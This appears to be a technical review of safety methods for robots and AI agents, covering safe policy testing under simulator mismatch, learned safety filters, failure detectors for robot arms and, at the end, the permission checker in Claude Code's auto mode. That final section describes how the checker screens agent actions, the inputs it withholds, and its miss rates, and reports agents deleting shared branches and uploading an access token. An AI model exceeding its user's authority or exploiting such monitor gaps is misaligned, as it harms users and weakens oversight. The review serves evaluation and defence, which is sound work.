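- Every cost has a known maximum.
- The product of the weights never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody uses the old policy's records to train or choose the candidate.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The recorded runs are independent, start from the same distribution of states, and take place in an environment whose physics does not change.

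The last assumption rules out distribution shift within the real environment. A worn motor or a wet winter would make the records out of date, and Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics among the problems they haven't yet solved.

The assumption about the cap failed in the paper's own experiments. If the cap never took effect, the average weight would be 1, but in the three test tasks it was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98. The missing weight makes the estimated cost too low, so the estimate understates the danger. In the first task, losing 20% of the weight at every step could hide a cost of up to 20, compared with a limit of 5. The real error is probably much smaller, because the cap takes effect mostly at late steps, which are discounted more heavily. Still, the proof of the 10% limit does not strictly cover these experiments.

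Data is the method's main expense. The slack s is the difference between the cost limit and the candidate's average weighted cost. If w is the largest possible weighted cost of a run and ℓ is the limit, and the allowance for later costs is negligible, the expected number of runs is at least

2 × ln(1/α) × (w − ℓ) ÷ s

A second bound, which grows with the variance of the costs divided by s², can be even higher. In the first task, w is about 272, ℓ is 5, and α for the first test is about 1.9%. A candidate with an average weighted cost of 3 would need more than 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, slightly over the maximum for one test. Even a candidate that never incurred a cost would need about 430 runs.

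A poor simulator makes this worse, because it produces candidates with little or no slack. A candidate over the limit has negative slack, and more data only makes its rejection more certain. If the assumptions hold, simulator errors therefore cause delays and rejected candidates instead of accidents.

### Results with miscalibrated simulators

Tangri and Calliess represented the real environment with a second simulator that had different settings, and used no physical robot. They ran each method 20 times per task.

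| Task | Cost limit | How the "real" environment differed | Steps used there by Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity: run fast without exceeding 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, less damping | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal: reach goals without entering hazard zones | 8 | The same, with actions delayed by one step | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake: cross a small grid without stepping on icy tiles | 1.4 | 30–40% success setting for moves instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

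Dejavu stayed within its stated risk level in all three tasks. HCPI, an older test of the same general kind, was also safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

SPiDR was safe here too, with less reward than Dejavu. This supports the original findings, although the conditions were favourable. The range of motor strengths and success settings used in SPiDR's training included the "real" values, and Tangri and Calliess tuned λ for each task in the "real" environment. Under the rule of making the penalty about as large as the cost, λ would have been 7, 0.66 and 120, but they used 0.1, 0.1 and 5. On IcyLake, the rule's value made training so cautious that it could not meet the budget at all. The rule may give a safe starting point,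 but its values were about 7 to 70 times too high for these tasks.

Twenty runs per task are too few to confirm a 10% limit on risk. Even if none of a task's runs had used an unsafe policy, the true risk in that task could be as high as 14%. One detail in IcyLake is also unexplained. Runs there last only 100 steps, and the formula for costs after the recording ends gives an allowance of 36.6, far above the limit of 1.4. A candidate could therefore pass only if the researchers assumed that no costs arise after a run ends.

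A real robot would add problems that a second simulator does not. At 50 control steps a second, 9.57 million steps would take about 53 hours, during which the robot's battery, joints and surroundings would change. The robot would also have to measure its costs reliably while it worked, which is easy for joint angles but much harder for a near miss with a person it may not have detected.

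## Learned safety filters in states they were not trained on

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's policy proposes and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter with two learned parts, a value function that estimates how close the robot is to inevitable failure and a backup policy that steers the robot away from failure. The value is a danger estimate in which low values mean danger.

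### How the value works

The calculation starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative after a failure. For a mobile robot, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The margin alone gives a warning too late. If a robot arm yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, the sweets stay inside for a moment, but they will fall out whatever the arm does next. The safety value V(s) should be negative from that moment on. It comes from the discounted safety Bellman equation:

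V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′)}

Here s′ is the state that follows the action. Taking the maximum assumes that the robot will do its best to avoid failure. The minimum keeps the worst moment along the way, so later safe moments cannot make up for a spill, whereas a cost critic adds up costs. The discount γ is below 1, so repeated calculation settles on a single answer.

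With γ = 0.9, the bag of sweets gives a three-state example:

| State | Margin | What can follow | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | Holding keeps the bag level, yanking tips it | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 |
| Tipped, sweets still inside | 0.5 | Every action leads to a spill | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.85 |
| Spilled | −1 | The sweets stay on the table | −1 |

The filter allows an action if the next state's value exceeds a threshold at or slightly above zero. It therefore blocks the yank, even though the tipped bag still has a positive margin. With a discount of γ = 0.3, however, the tipped bag would have a value of 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, and a filter with a threshold of zero would allow the yank.

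### Why a controller finds the errors

Training data can't correct the learned value in states they don't cover, and the output doesn't show that the value is a guess. Suppose the training data contain no sideways jerk of a tipped bag, and the model wrongly predicts that a jerk would level it. The value of the tipped bag becomes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min{0.5, 1} = 0.5, so the filter now allows the yank. Once the bag has tipped, the backup policy chooses the jerk because that action has the highest predicted value.

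Underestimating an action's safety would have done no harm in this example, because the maximum depends only on the action that looks safest. The problem grows with the number of actions, since one overestimate is enough to make the state look safe. If 20 actions all lead to failure and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Taking the minimum of this maximum and the current safety margin doesn't help, because the margin stays positive until the failure happens.

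A failure predictor that only raises alarms is affected only by errors in the states the car happens to reach. A backup policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it tends to steer the car towards states where those estimates are too high.

### From simulated rooms to a real building

Hsu, Ren and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), combined a filter of this kind with a guarantee about new rooms. They divided the work into three stages:

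1. In "Sim", they trained a task policy and a backup policy on camera images from 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture. The discount started at 0.8 and rose towards 1. The task policy also received a random input that changed its route, so training produced a whole distribution of policies.
2. In "Lab", they adjusted that distribution in 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts while the filter was active. A company might use a test site for this stage, but these rooms were simulated too.
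3. In "Real", a four-legged robot walked to targets in ten places in a Princeton engineering building.

The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound, a statistical lower limit on the average result in new rooms:

true rate ≥ average rate in the Lab rooms − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N]

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far the Lab stage moved the distribution of policies from its starting point P₀. N is the number of Lab rooms, and δ is the chance that the bound fails, here 1%. Even if the distribution does not move, the deduction is 6.6 percentage points with 1,000 rooms and 19.5 points with 100. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of the bound.

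The table shows the share of runs without a collision. The comparison methods are a distribution of policies with no filter, and SQRL, an earlier method whose critic predicts the probability of a collision instead of the closest approach.

| | With the filter | No filter | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | 70.8% | 30.4% | None |
| New simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Physical robot | 86.7% (26 of 30) | 43.3% (13 of 30) | 66.7% (20 of 30) |

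The robot did better than the guaranteed minimum, but 30 runs are consistent with a true success rate between about 69% and 96%, even if the runs are treated as independent. They may not be, because the robot made three runs in each of only ten places. The guarantee is also modest, since it allows a collision in 29% of runs.

More importantly, the bound assumes that the Lab rooms and the real rooms come from the same distribution. Hsu and colleagues chose real rooms whose furniture and difficulty resembled those of the Lab rooms, so the trials tested transfer from simulated to physical rooms, but not to unfamiliar kinds of room. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, point out that an unmodelled fault can break the assumptions behind such guarantees. Their method recalibrates the simulator when it detects an anomaly, and their tests include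 a robot driving over snow with a broken wheel axle.

The trials counted collisions and arrivals, which provide little evidence of whether the predicted distances to obstacles were right. One result suggests they were not. In one room, the filter kept steering the robot away from the centre, and all three runs ended without reaching the target. The robot reached it when the safety distance was reduced. More caution did not always help in simulation either. As the threshold on the predicted distance rose from 0.05 to 0.10 and then 0.15, the success rate rose from 67.8% to 78.6%, then fell to 76.2%. In one simulated run at the most cautious setting, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and into a tight space by a wall, where it failed to escape.

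### Filters inside learned world models

Sweets sliding around in a soft bag are hard to simulate, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained the filter in a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what follows from each action. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a transition model predicts the next latent state. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin. The value and the backup policy are then learned entirely from predicted futures, which avoids many real spills but makes the filter only as good as the world model.

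The filter was nearly as good as one with perfect information when the recordings covered the situation well. For a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues could calculate whether a crash was avoidable from each state. Starting from 250 states in which it was avoidable, the image-based backup policy avoided a crash in 240, and a policy that received the car's true position did so in 246. In another test, the recordings contained no right turns, and the filter classified a crash as unavoidable if only a right turn could prevent it. Missing data can therefore also make a filter too cautious.

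For the hardware trials, the researchers trained the filter on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them and spilled sweets in 150 of the other 300. The researchers then tested the filter on a deliberately bad policy, which had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations with bags sealed on the inside. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter. With the filter, there were 4 spills, three of a single sweet and one of 24% of the bag. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than 3% of the time. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

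Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on bags that were not in the training data by replaying a lifting motion known to cause spills. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder correctly treated all the bags as similar objects, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, this was concept shift, because the same action had different consequences in a scene that looked familiar.

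### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model can mislead a safety filter. A simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the training recordings never showed it entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place outside it. The model tends to produce scenes like those in its training data, and most of those were safe. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

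This also means that checking whether a predicted scene looks normal is not enough. Their method, UNISafe, checks the step that led to it. Several networks predict the next latent state from the present one and the action, each as a probability distribution. The uncertainty u is

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is an entropy, a measure of spread. For example, if two networks are certain of two different outcomes, the average distribution is split evenly between them. Its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, while each network's own entropy is zero, so u is 0.69. If both networks instead predict the same even split, the two terms cancel and u is zero. The measure therefore picks up missing knowledge and leaves out randomness on which the networks agree.

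Seo and colleagues then redefine the margin as the smaller of the old margin and κ(ε − u), where u is the uncertainty, ε is its threshold and κ is a scaling constant. Any step with u above ε now counts as a failure. In the sweets example, if the networks disagree enough about the sideways jerk to give it a margin of −1, the value of the tipped bag falls back from 0.5 to −0.85, and the filter blocks the yank. SPiDR also penalized disagreement, but as an extra cost that good behaviour elsewhere could offset.

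A conformal procedure sets ε so that few familiar recordings exceed it. That limits false alarms but promises nothing about the miss rate, which the researchers had to measure. They trained a filter on 1,000 safe drives that never entered a forbidden region and compared it with the correct answer:

| Threshold | Doomed or failed states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
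| Calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |

The calibrated threshold worked well here, but setting it modestly too high would have made the filter nearly useless. A variant that used only the predicted latent states, without the actions, missed 44% of the unsafe states, as one would expect if the predictions look normal.

In the next, harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, starting from 1,000 random positions. LatentSafe, the earlier filter, does not account for uncertainty.

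| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance between networks | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe, but it overrode the task policy about five times as often and still failed in one run in five. The version with plain variance, which does not separate missing knowledge from randomness, had the lowest failure rate but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

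Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a physical robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a wooden tower and puts it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and fewer ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. Because a replay doesn't adapt after the filter intervenes, this is stronger evidence that UNISafe stops known mistakes than that it keeps a whole game safe.

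A prediction can also be wrong without the networks disagreeing. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model may be inaccurate in familiar situations, and that the networks, which are separate from it, may not reflect its true uncertainty. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. UNISafe would probably not have flagged the M&M's bags before the lift, because the networks use the same latent state that made those bags look like Skittles.

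*SAFTER* (2026) relies less on a learned value. Its filter calculates whether a prescribed backup manoeuvre could still bring the robot to safety within a limited time. The paper reports robust navigation in changed layouts, in simulation and on a real robot with 30 trials per map. The calculation requires a correct model of how the robot responds during the manoeuvre. Even 30 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%.

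### Dangers that the sensors cannot show

Some hazards don't show in camera images, so training on more of those images doesn't help a model detect them. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter did so in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

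A routine accuracy check would have given little warning. A simple classifier that read the encoded camera images was right about overheating 87% of the time, mainly because most images were safe. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They recommend measuring mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about safety that an observation removes. They estimated this at 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for infrared, though their data split left only four recordings for the evaluation.

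The camera-only model also predicted overheating in many cases where the arm had lifted the pan and the wax stayed safe. This may explain why the filter rarely acted. If the model predicts as much danger from lifting the pan as from leaving it, the value does not steer the backup policy toward lifting.

In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill only once it had happened. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated a failure probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, only one such movement got an estimate that low. The choice of bottle probably explains part of the camera-only model's error. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, so even a camera-only estimate calibrated on the training mix would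 have been too low for trials that all used a full one.

UNISafe's uncertainty measure is poorly suited to this problem because it subtracts randomness in the outcome, and networks that receive only camera images cannot distinguish the effect of a hidden temperature from such randomness. Kim and colleagues instead used the extra sensors during training so that the latent state would retain any faint visual signs of heat, then ran the robot with the ordinary camera alone. For the rice, they recalibrated how readily the filter intervenes. Both changes made the robot safer and more cautious. Recalibration does not help the filter distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so the filter must block some harmless pours to prevent spills.

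A hazard may also be visible in the camera image but missing from the encoder's output. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested this with a ball in a maze and a randomly placed block that appeared only in the images. It compared three filters: one with its own latent state trained for safety, one that used the planner's latent state, and one that used a latent state trained jointly for planning and safety. In the main comparison, the first filter kept the information about the block and rejected about half as many safe actions as either of the others. At one of the other thresholds tested, all three rejected equally many safe actions.

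## Failure detectors for robot arms in unfamiliar scenes

A failure detector warns that a robot's task is about to fail, so that the robot can stop, back up or wait for a person. Unlike a safety filter, it does not override the robot's actions. The detectors in this section monitor manipulation policies, networks that control a robot arm from camera images. Many failures are harmless, such as a badly folded towel, but the same kind of error can make the arm drop a glass or cause a collision.

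Some detectors learn only from successful runs and treat anything unfamiliar as a sign of failure, much as SelfOracle did for cars. Others learn from both successful and failed runs, using the policy's internal features. Both kinds often set their alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which provides a guarantee about false alarms.

### Scores learned from successful runs

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues present FAIL-Detect, a detector that needs no examples of failure. A robot putting a square nut on a peg can drop it early, drop it late, leave it tilted or never pick it up, and nobody can list every failure in advance. Successful runs are easier to get, because the robot's policy learns by imitating human demonstrations.

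Xu and colleagues compared several scores. The most consistent, logpZO, works as follows:

1. Engineers train a network on observations (image features and joint positions) from successful demonstrations. The network learns to turn each observation into random noise.
2. While the robot works, the network converts each new observation O into a noise estimate, Z = O + f(O), where f(O) is the change that the network predicts.
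3. The score is ‖Z‖², the sum of the squares of Z's components. It tends to be higher for unfamiliar observations, because training never adjusted the network's response to them.

This takes about 0.04 seconds per step. STAC, an earlier method that generates 256 action plans at each step and compares them with the previous ones, took 1.45 seconds.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

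Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past scores without assuming that they follow a particular curve. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs that they did not use for training, and want at most 10% of future successful runs to cause an alarm. With n runs and a target of α, they sort the scores and take the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

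Here 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

The rule works if the scores of the old and new successful runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. A new successful run is then equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 47th to 51st, and the chance of that is 5 in 51, or 9.8%. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

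The 9.8% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. For any one set of 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate would lie between about 4% and 17% nine times out of ten. Strict targets also require a minimum number of runs, which is 19 for a 5% target. With only 12 runs, the formula gives the 13th smallest score, which does not exist.

Scores also rise and fall naturally during a task, so FAIL-Detect uses a version called functional conformal prediction, whose threshold changes over time. One group of successful runs provides the average score at each moment. For each run in another group, the program finds the largest deviation from that average, and the conformal rule uses these deviations to set a margin above the average. Because the margin is based on each run's largest deviation, the guarantee covers whole runs, so at most a share α of successful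 runs should cause any alarm.

A threshold set on individual steps gives a much weaker guarantee. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, set theirs at the 95th percentile of step scores from undisturbed simulated runs. Their quietest monitor was in a warning state for only 2.6% of steps but still averaged 3.3 separate warnings per run.

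The guarantee applies only to successful runs, so it limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the rule would still hold false alarms to about 10%, but the detector would miss about 90% of failures. Measuring the miss rate requires failed runs.

**New scenes.** A run in a new scene is not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.62 and a new tablecloth adds 0.2 to every score. Any successful run that would have scored above 0.42 on the old table now causes a false alarm. If 20 of the 50 calibration runs scored that high, the false-alarm rate rises from about 10% to about 40%. If the new scene lowered the scores instead, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures. Some conformal methods adjust the threshold after deployment, but the ones described here keep it fixed.

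### FAIL-Detect in simulation and on physical arms

Xu and colleagues set a 5% target for false alarms. The simulation figures in the table are for their main policy.

| | Simulation | Physical robot with two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Put a nut on a peg, pass a hammer between arms, move a can, assemble a frame | Fold a towel, clean up a spill |
| Unfamiliar scenes | The camera moves up 10 cm during the run | A crumpled towel beside a spatula, or a green cleaning towel instead of a white or grey one |
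| Successful runs that set the margin | 523 to 693 per task | 12 to 23 |
| Test runs per task and condition | 1,000 or 2,000 | 20 or 50 |
| Average balanced accuracy of the best score | About 76% | About 74% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing gives 50%. The two averages cover familiar and altered conditions together. They somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because they use the best score in each test, and an engineer has to choose one beforehand. logpZO would have been a reasonable choice, since it ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the robot.

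In simulation, thresholds set on familiar runs worked almost as well after the camera was moved. On the physical robot, most detectors with such thresholds flagged most runs in the new scenes, and in some cases they raised false alarms on almost every successful run. Thresholds set on successful runs in the new scene generally worked better, but the robot must first succeed there many times without a reliable detector. Limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 19 runs, and five of the eight physical set-ups had fewer. With 12 runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score limits false alarms only to 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

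Xu and colleagues point out that successful runs in the new scenes were often slow and jerky, and suggest that these runs should perhaps count as failures. That is a fair reason to want a warning, but an alarm on nearly every run doesn't help an operator decide which runs to stop.

On average, the fastest scores triggered an alarm before a typical successful run would have ended. The study did not systematically measure how far the alarm preceded the failure. In its examples, the alarm came as the nut slipped from the gripper or as a fold went wrong, too late to prevent the error but perhaps early enough to limit the damage. Detection was much faster when the threshold varied over time. On the nut task, where a successful run takes about 151 steps, STAC's average detection time fell from 352 steps with a constant threshold to 119 with a varying one.

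### Scores from a policy's internal features

Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous is a poor fit for robots meant to take on new tasks. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they may receive instructions that no one tested. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one detector on successes and failures from many tasks.

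SAFE reads the vector e that the policy computes in its last layer before producing an action. In the simpler version, a small network g turns each vector into a single number, and the failure score is a running total:

score at step t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the totals for failed runs and lowers them for successful ones. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

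A detector that keeps a running total can end up measuring how long a run lasts rather than whether the robot is failing. In LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, a run stops when the robot succeeds but continues to the time limit when it fails, so a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring every run of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

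They trained the detector on some tasks and held others out. The table gives the AUROC of the simpler version. The policies π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models.

| Policy and setting | Tasks and runs | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 10 tasks, 50 runs each | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0, LIBERO | 10 tasks, 50 runs each | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 10 tasks, 50 runs each | 0.901 | 0.804 |
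| π0, SimplerEnv simulator | 8 tasks, 100 runs each | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 13 tasks, 60 runs each | 0.868 | 0.642 |

The largest drop was on the physical arm. The detector had trained on runs from that arm, so the new tasks caused the drop rather than a sim-to-real gap. Gu and colleagues suggest that the physical tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common. The figures for familiar tasks slightly overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers also used those test runs to choose its settings.

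The conformal guarantee did not reliably hold on unseen tasks either. With thresholds calibrated on familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to the target in two of the five settings and above it in the other three. Gu and colleagues still use the method as a principled way to choose a threshold, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the target as the actual false-alarm rate.

**Warning time.** A person watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. With a 15% false-alarm target, SAFE often raised the alarm before that point. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Little can have gone wrong by then, so the score probably reflects a task or starting position in which the policy often fails. Such a warning can help an operator decide whether to start the task, but it does not show when to step in.

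Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, trace SAFE's poor timing to its training labels. SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal movements before anything goes wrong. Their detector uses labels for individual steps, which people add only to the runs where the detector is least certain.

### Tests by other groups

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested both designs with other policies and another physical arm. Its version of logpZO also learned from failed runs, so the results do not directly test the success-only design. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

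| Setting | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | logpZO, familiar tasks | logpZO, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 82% | 78% | 66% | 55% |
| π0, LIBERO | 87% | 80% | 79% | 68% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulator | 79% | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| π0.5, physical arm, cubes | 99% | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| π0.5, physical arm, kitchen | 78% | 88% | 90% | 84% |

Accuracy fell on unseen tasks in eight of the ten comparisons, but the drop varied so much that accuracy on familiar tasks is a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones. SAFE was nearly perfect on familiar cube tasks and lost 19 percentage points on new ones, but it improved on new kitchen tasks. Park and colleagues' own detector, which learns to find the most suspicious moment in a failed run, reached 91% and 97% on the unseen physical tasks.

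*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on familiar tasks in changed scenes, with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. On a physical arm, SAFE's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.41 with π0 and 0.75 with π0-FAST. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, because about 60% of the test runs failed. This comparison puts SAFE at a disadvantage because its scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of them impractical. Even so, SAFE's alarms with π0 were a poor guide to which runs would fail.

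Rajaprakash and colleagues then added altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration runs, which raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81. This helps with changes engineers can anticipate, but the researchers acknowledge it does not restore the conformal guarantee. Mahato and Ren found a similar limit in simulation. Their monitor of OpenVLA's internal features was trained on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. It had an AUROC of 0.972 on that kind of change and 0.689 when the image was shifted instead.

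In another experiment, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector entirely in simulation and used a modest number of physical runs only to set its threshold. It outperformed one trained and calibrated on a smaller set of physical runs. A detector can evidently learn much of what distinguishes failure from success from simulated runs.

### SafeLoop and the part that needed real data

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, separate the danger estimate from the decision about what to do with it. SafeLoop runs alongside an unmodified vision-language-action model and has two learned parts:

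- A risk predictor uses the last three camera frames, the joint positions, the instruction and the proposed action. It estimates the probability of a hazard in the near future and the time until it happens, separately for the robot's body (such as a collision or a stuck arm) and for objects (such as a drop).
- A decision policy receives these four numbers, the joint positions and a few other values, but no images. About once a second, it chooses whether to continue, save the current position as safe, or move the arm back to a saved position and let the model try again.

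Unlike the detectors above, SafeLoop counts hazards separately from ordinary failures such as a missed grasp. Lou and colleagues compared several methods on 24 simulated tasks with 16 runs each, using π0 to control the arm.

| Method | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| SAFE with backtracking | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
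| SafeLoop with fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop with the learned decision policy | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

SAFE prevented slightly more body hazards, but its score often rose only after an object had fallen. SafeLoop worked almost as well with fixed thresholds as with its learned decision policy, so most of its benefit came from the risk predictor and the ability to move back. The two versions differed by about 8 runs out of 384 for each type of hazard, which could be chance.

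For the physical tests, the researchers fine-tuned the risk predictor on labelled images from the real robot and transferred the decision policy unchanged from simulation. The robot folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and task success stayed about the same.

The result shows that a decision policy can move to a physical robot without further training if a suitable predictor supplies its danger estimates. This is plausible because new lighting or a new background affects the policy mainly through the predictor's outputs, which are the four risk numbers and two probabilities that describe the current state. Lou and colleagues say the policy is reusable as long as the four risk numbers remain calibrated. A 70% chance of a collision soon should call for the same response in a simulator and a real room, even though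 the images differ greatly.

The study reports no physical runs without the fine-tuning, so it does not show whether the predictor needed real data. The physical tests also did not compare the learned decision policy with fixed thresholds, so they do not show how much the policy's training in simulation helped. The experiment by Rajaprakash and colleagues suggests that adjusting a threshold with a few real runs might have been enough, but it used a different kind of detector.

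There were also few physical runs. If the number of runs with a hazard in a single task fell from 9 out of 25 to 2 out of 25, that would be a 78% reduction, but one or two more such runs would change the figure considerably. Lou and colleagues chart the results for each task without listing the counts.

A drop in hazards also does not show that the risk numbers were calibrated on the real robot. Moving the arm back can prevent the predicted hazard, as braking can prevent a crash, which leaves the prediction untested. The researchers could test calibration by running the predictor without letting it intervene, in tasks where a collision would do little harm, and counting how often the predicted hazards happen.

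## Permission checkers for coding agents on test sets and in real sessions

Unlike the failure detectors for robot arms, which learned from recorded runs, a permission checker for a coding agent usually works from written instructions. It is a general-purpose language model whose prompt lists what to block and explains how to tell whether the user has allowed an action. An error rate measured on one set of actions may not hold on another, even though the checker, unlike some guard models, was not trained on agent records from a sandbox. Published miss rates for the checker in Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, range from 5.7% to 81%, depending mostly on which actions the testers chose.

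### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs shell commands and uses the network on a programmer's behalf. It originally asked for approval before most of these steps, and users approved 93% of the requests. People who approve that often tend to stop reading the requests, and some users turned them off altogether. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a second model that decides in the user's place. This model is meant to prevent incidents like those in Anthropic's internal log, where an agent deleted shared branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) after misinterpreting an instruction, or uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

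An action goes through these steps:

1. Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the checker, because programmers can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.
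4. A fast filter answers yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
5. If the filter flags the action, the model receives the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.
6. If the checker blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own actions, and removes tool outputs because they could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the checker did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things users had clearly asked for. Without tool outputs, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the checker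 has no way to determine where the number came from.

The checker's prompt contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. It makes a few exceptions, such as for installing software that the project already lists as required. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user approves it, so a request to clean up branches does not cover deleting a whole batch of them. The checker therefore has to estimate both how harmful an action would be and whether the user has consented to it.

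### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic measured the checker on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Fast filter alone | Full checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's request | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |

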